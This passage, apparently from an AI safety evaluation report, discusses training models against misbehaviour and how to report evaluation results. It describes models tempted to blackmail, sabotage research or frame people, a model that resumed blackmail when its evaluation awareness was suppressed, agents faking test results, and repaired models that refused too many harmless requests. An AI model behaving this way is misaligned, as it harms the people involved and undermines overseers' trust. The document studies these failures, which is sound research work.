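Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in three scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also explained the assistant's values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such transcripts lowered it to about 1%. However, this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in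 separate automated audits.

A better result came from conversations in which the user, not the AI, faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. These conversations matched the best result on the lures with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did best in an automated audit.

Chen and colleagues had AI agents search for training methods that reduce failures such as deception, sycophancy and reward hacking in small open models. For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers then tested the chosen method with Petri, which had not been used to choose it. For almost every failure, the trained model misbehaved less in this test than the untrained one. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over.

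| What the repair targeted | Result on the target | Result on separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues: scenarios like the lures | Misbehaviour down from 22% to as little as 1% | No reduction in held-out audits |
| Kutasov and colleagues: advice to users with dilemmas | About the same as the best result above | Best result in an automated audit |
| Chen and colleagues: one prompt-injection benchmark | 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score closed | 2.0% closed on one other benchmark, and 11.9% lost on another |
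| Chen and colleagues: several benchmarks for each failure | 26% to 96% of the gap closed, depending on the failure | Less misbehaviour in Petri audits for almost every failure |

The two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. In both, narrow training improved results on the test it targeted and little else, while training that was more varied or addressed the reasons for good behaviour also improved results on other tests. However, neither the result in the second row nor the one in the last row shows transfer between objectives. Chen and colleagues' Petri audits looked for the same failure that the training had targeted, in new scenarios. Chen and colleagues also repaired different failures in different models, so their main results can't show whether a model trained against jailbreaks also becomes less likely to cheat.

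A smaller experiment by Kutasov and colleagues comes closer. They trained versions of a model against a harm attacker, mostly on harmful requests and jailbreak attempts. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some of these conversations made the model improve faster on the three lures, even though the tools were never useful. So training against a harm attacker can also reduce failures under a lure objective, at least when the training is varied.

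Repairs can also make a model worse under another objective. In Chen and colleagues' ten main experiments, the repaired models followed instructions less accurately every time, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five cases. Each drop alone could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but their samples were small enough that this check would usually miss a drop of less than about 11 points. When they later reduced ten failures together in a larger model, the version with the best safety score, 48.0, refused too many harmless requests to be acceptable. The best acceptable version scored 21.6. A developer who repairs harmful behaviour should therefore run the degradation search again afterwards.

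### Keeping one objective out of training

Once a developer trains on a test, a good score no longer shows how the system behaves elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios like the lures makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models Anthropic trained this way. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. It also began to blackmail again when researchers suppressed its internal signs of evaluation awareness.

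Evaluators have good reason to keep at least one objective out of training, and lures are the best candidate. Training directly against a particular jailbreak is reasonable, as Kutasov and colleagues accept, because the jailbreak itself is the problem. Training on difficult repair jobs makes the agent better at its work. But a lure such as a blackmail scenario is useful mainly as a sample of the many situations nobody has written down, and training on close copies makes it less representative of them.

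Choosing between versions of a model by their scores on a test also makes the test less reliable as an independent check, though more slowly than working directly to raise the score. Chen and colleagues handled this well in their main experiments by using one hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods and keeping Petri for the final check. In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 until it scored 65% in a Petri audit, close to the released model's 72%. Because Sonnet 5 was working directly to raise the Petri score, this result is weaker evidence that the improvement would appear in a different audit.

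A developer who finds a dangerous failure can't leave it in place just to keep the test valid, but can repair it with training that doesn't resemble the test, as Kutasov and colleagues did with the advice conversations. If that isn't enough, the developer should train on the scenario, stop using it as evidence and write a new one. Published scenarios may need replacing anyway, because later models' training data can include descriptions of them. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training predated the publication of the blackmail scenario.

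### What a report has to state

Readers will compare the success rates in a report even when the comparison isn't meaningful. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for a meaningful comparison: the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and the measurements must be valid. Rates for different objectives fail the first condition. If an agent fails 5% of degradation attempts and 2% of lures, that doesn't show it is more than twice as prone to degradation, because the two kinds of attempt have nothing in common. Rates for the same objective also fail the first condition if one counts single attempts and the other counts the best of many.

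The second condition can fail even when two tests use the same judge. Suppose two systems each give harmful replies half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. On the first system, it flags 76% of harmful replies and 16% of harmless ones. On the second, it flags 90% and 30%. The reported rates of harmful replies will be about 46% and 60%, although the true rate is 50% for both. A report should therefore give the judge's false positive and false negative rates for each system and each attack method, not just its overall accuracy.

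The test cases need checking too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had used to test a ban on political activities, and found that only one clearly broke the policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, describe a useful precaution from their work at Scale AI, which sells such tests. Their graders rate how harmful a request is before they see the reply, because a dangerous reply makes an innocent request look malicious. They also write down what counts as a violation before testing starts.

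Evaluators must also state what they counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's report that Claude 2, an early model, gave harmful replies to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't say how many were harmful. Readers can work out the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful reply, but not how often a user would have received one.

Similar prompts provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If prompts come in families of m, and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, then n prompts provide about as much information as n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones.

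For a lure search on the invoicing agent, a sufficient report could be short. The entries here are invented:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and objective | The agent doesn't fake test results; lure |
| Definition of failure, fixed before testing | Any change to the tests, or code written to recognise the tested inputs |
| Situations covered | 30 repair jobs with an editable test file and no other agents |
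| Number of trials and how they count | 300 runs, ten per job; the rate is the share of runs |
| Judge's errors on this agent | Caught 27 of 30 planted cheats; wrongly flagged 2 of 100 honest repairs |
| Control | 300 runs of the same jobs with a quick repair available |
| Openings noticed | 180 runs |
| Signs that the agent recognised a test | 12 runs |
| User's task completed honestly | 240 runs |
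| Use in training | None, either for training or for choosing between versions |

If the judge finds no cheating in the 300 runs, only the 180 in which the agent noticed the opening count as evidence. Even if those runs were independent and the judge were perfect, the true rate of cheating among such runs could be as high as 1.7%. The real upper limit is higher because the runs come from at most 30 jobs and the judge misses about one cheat in ten.
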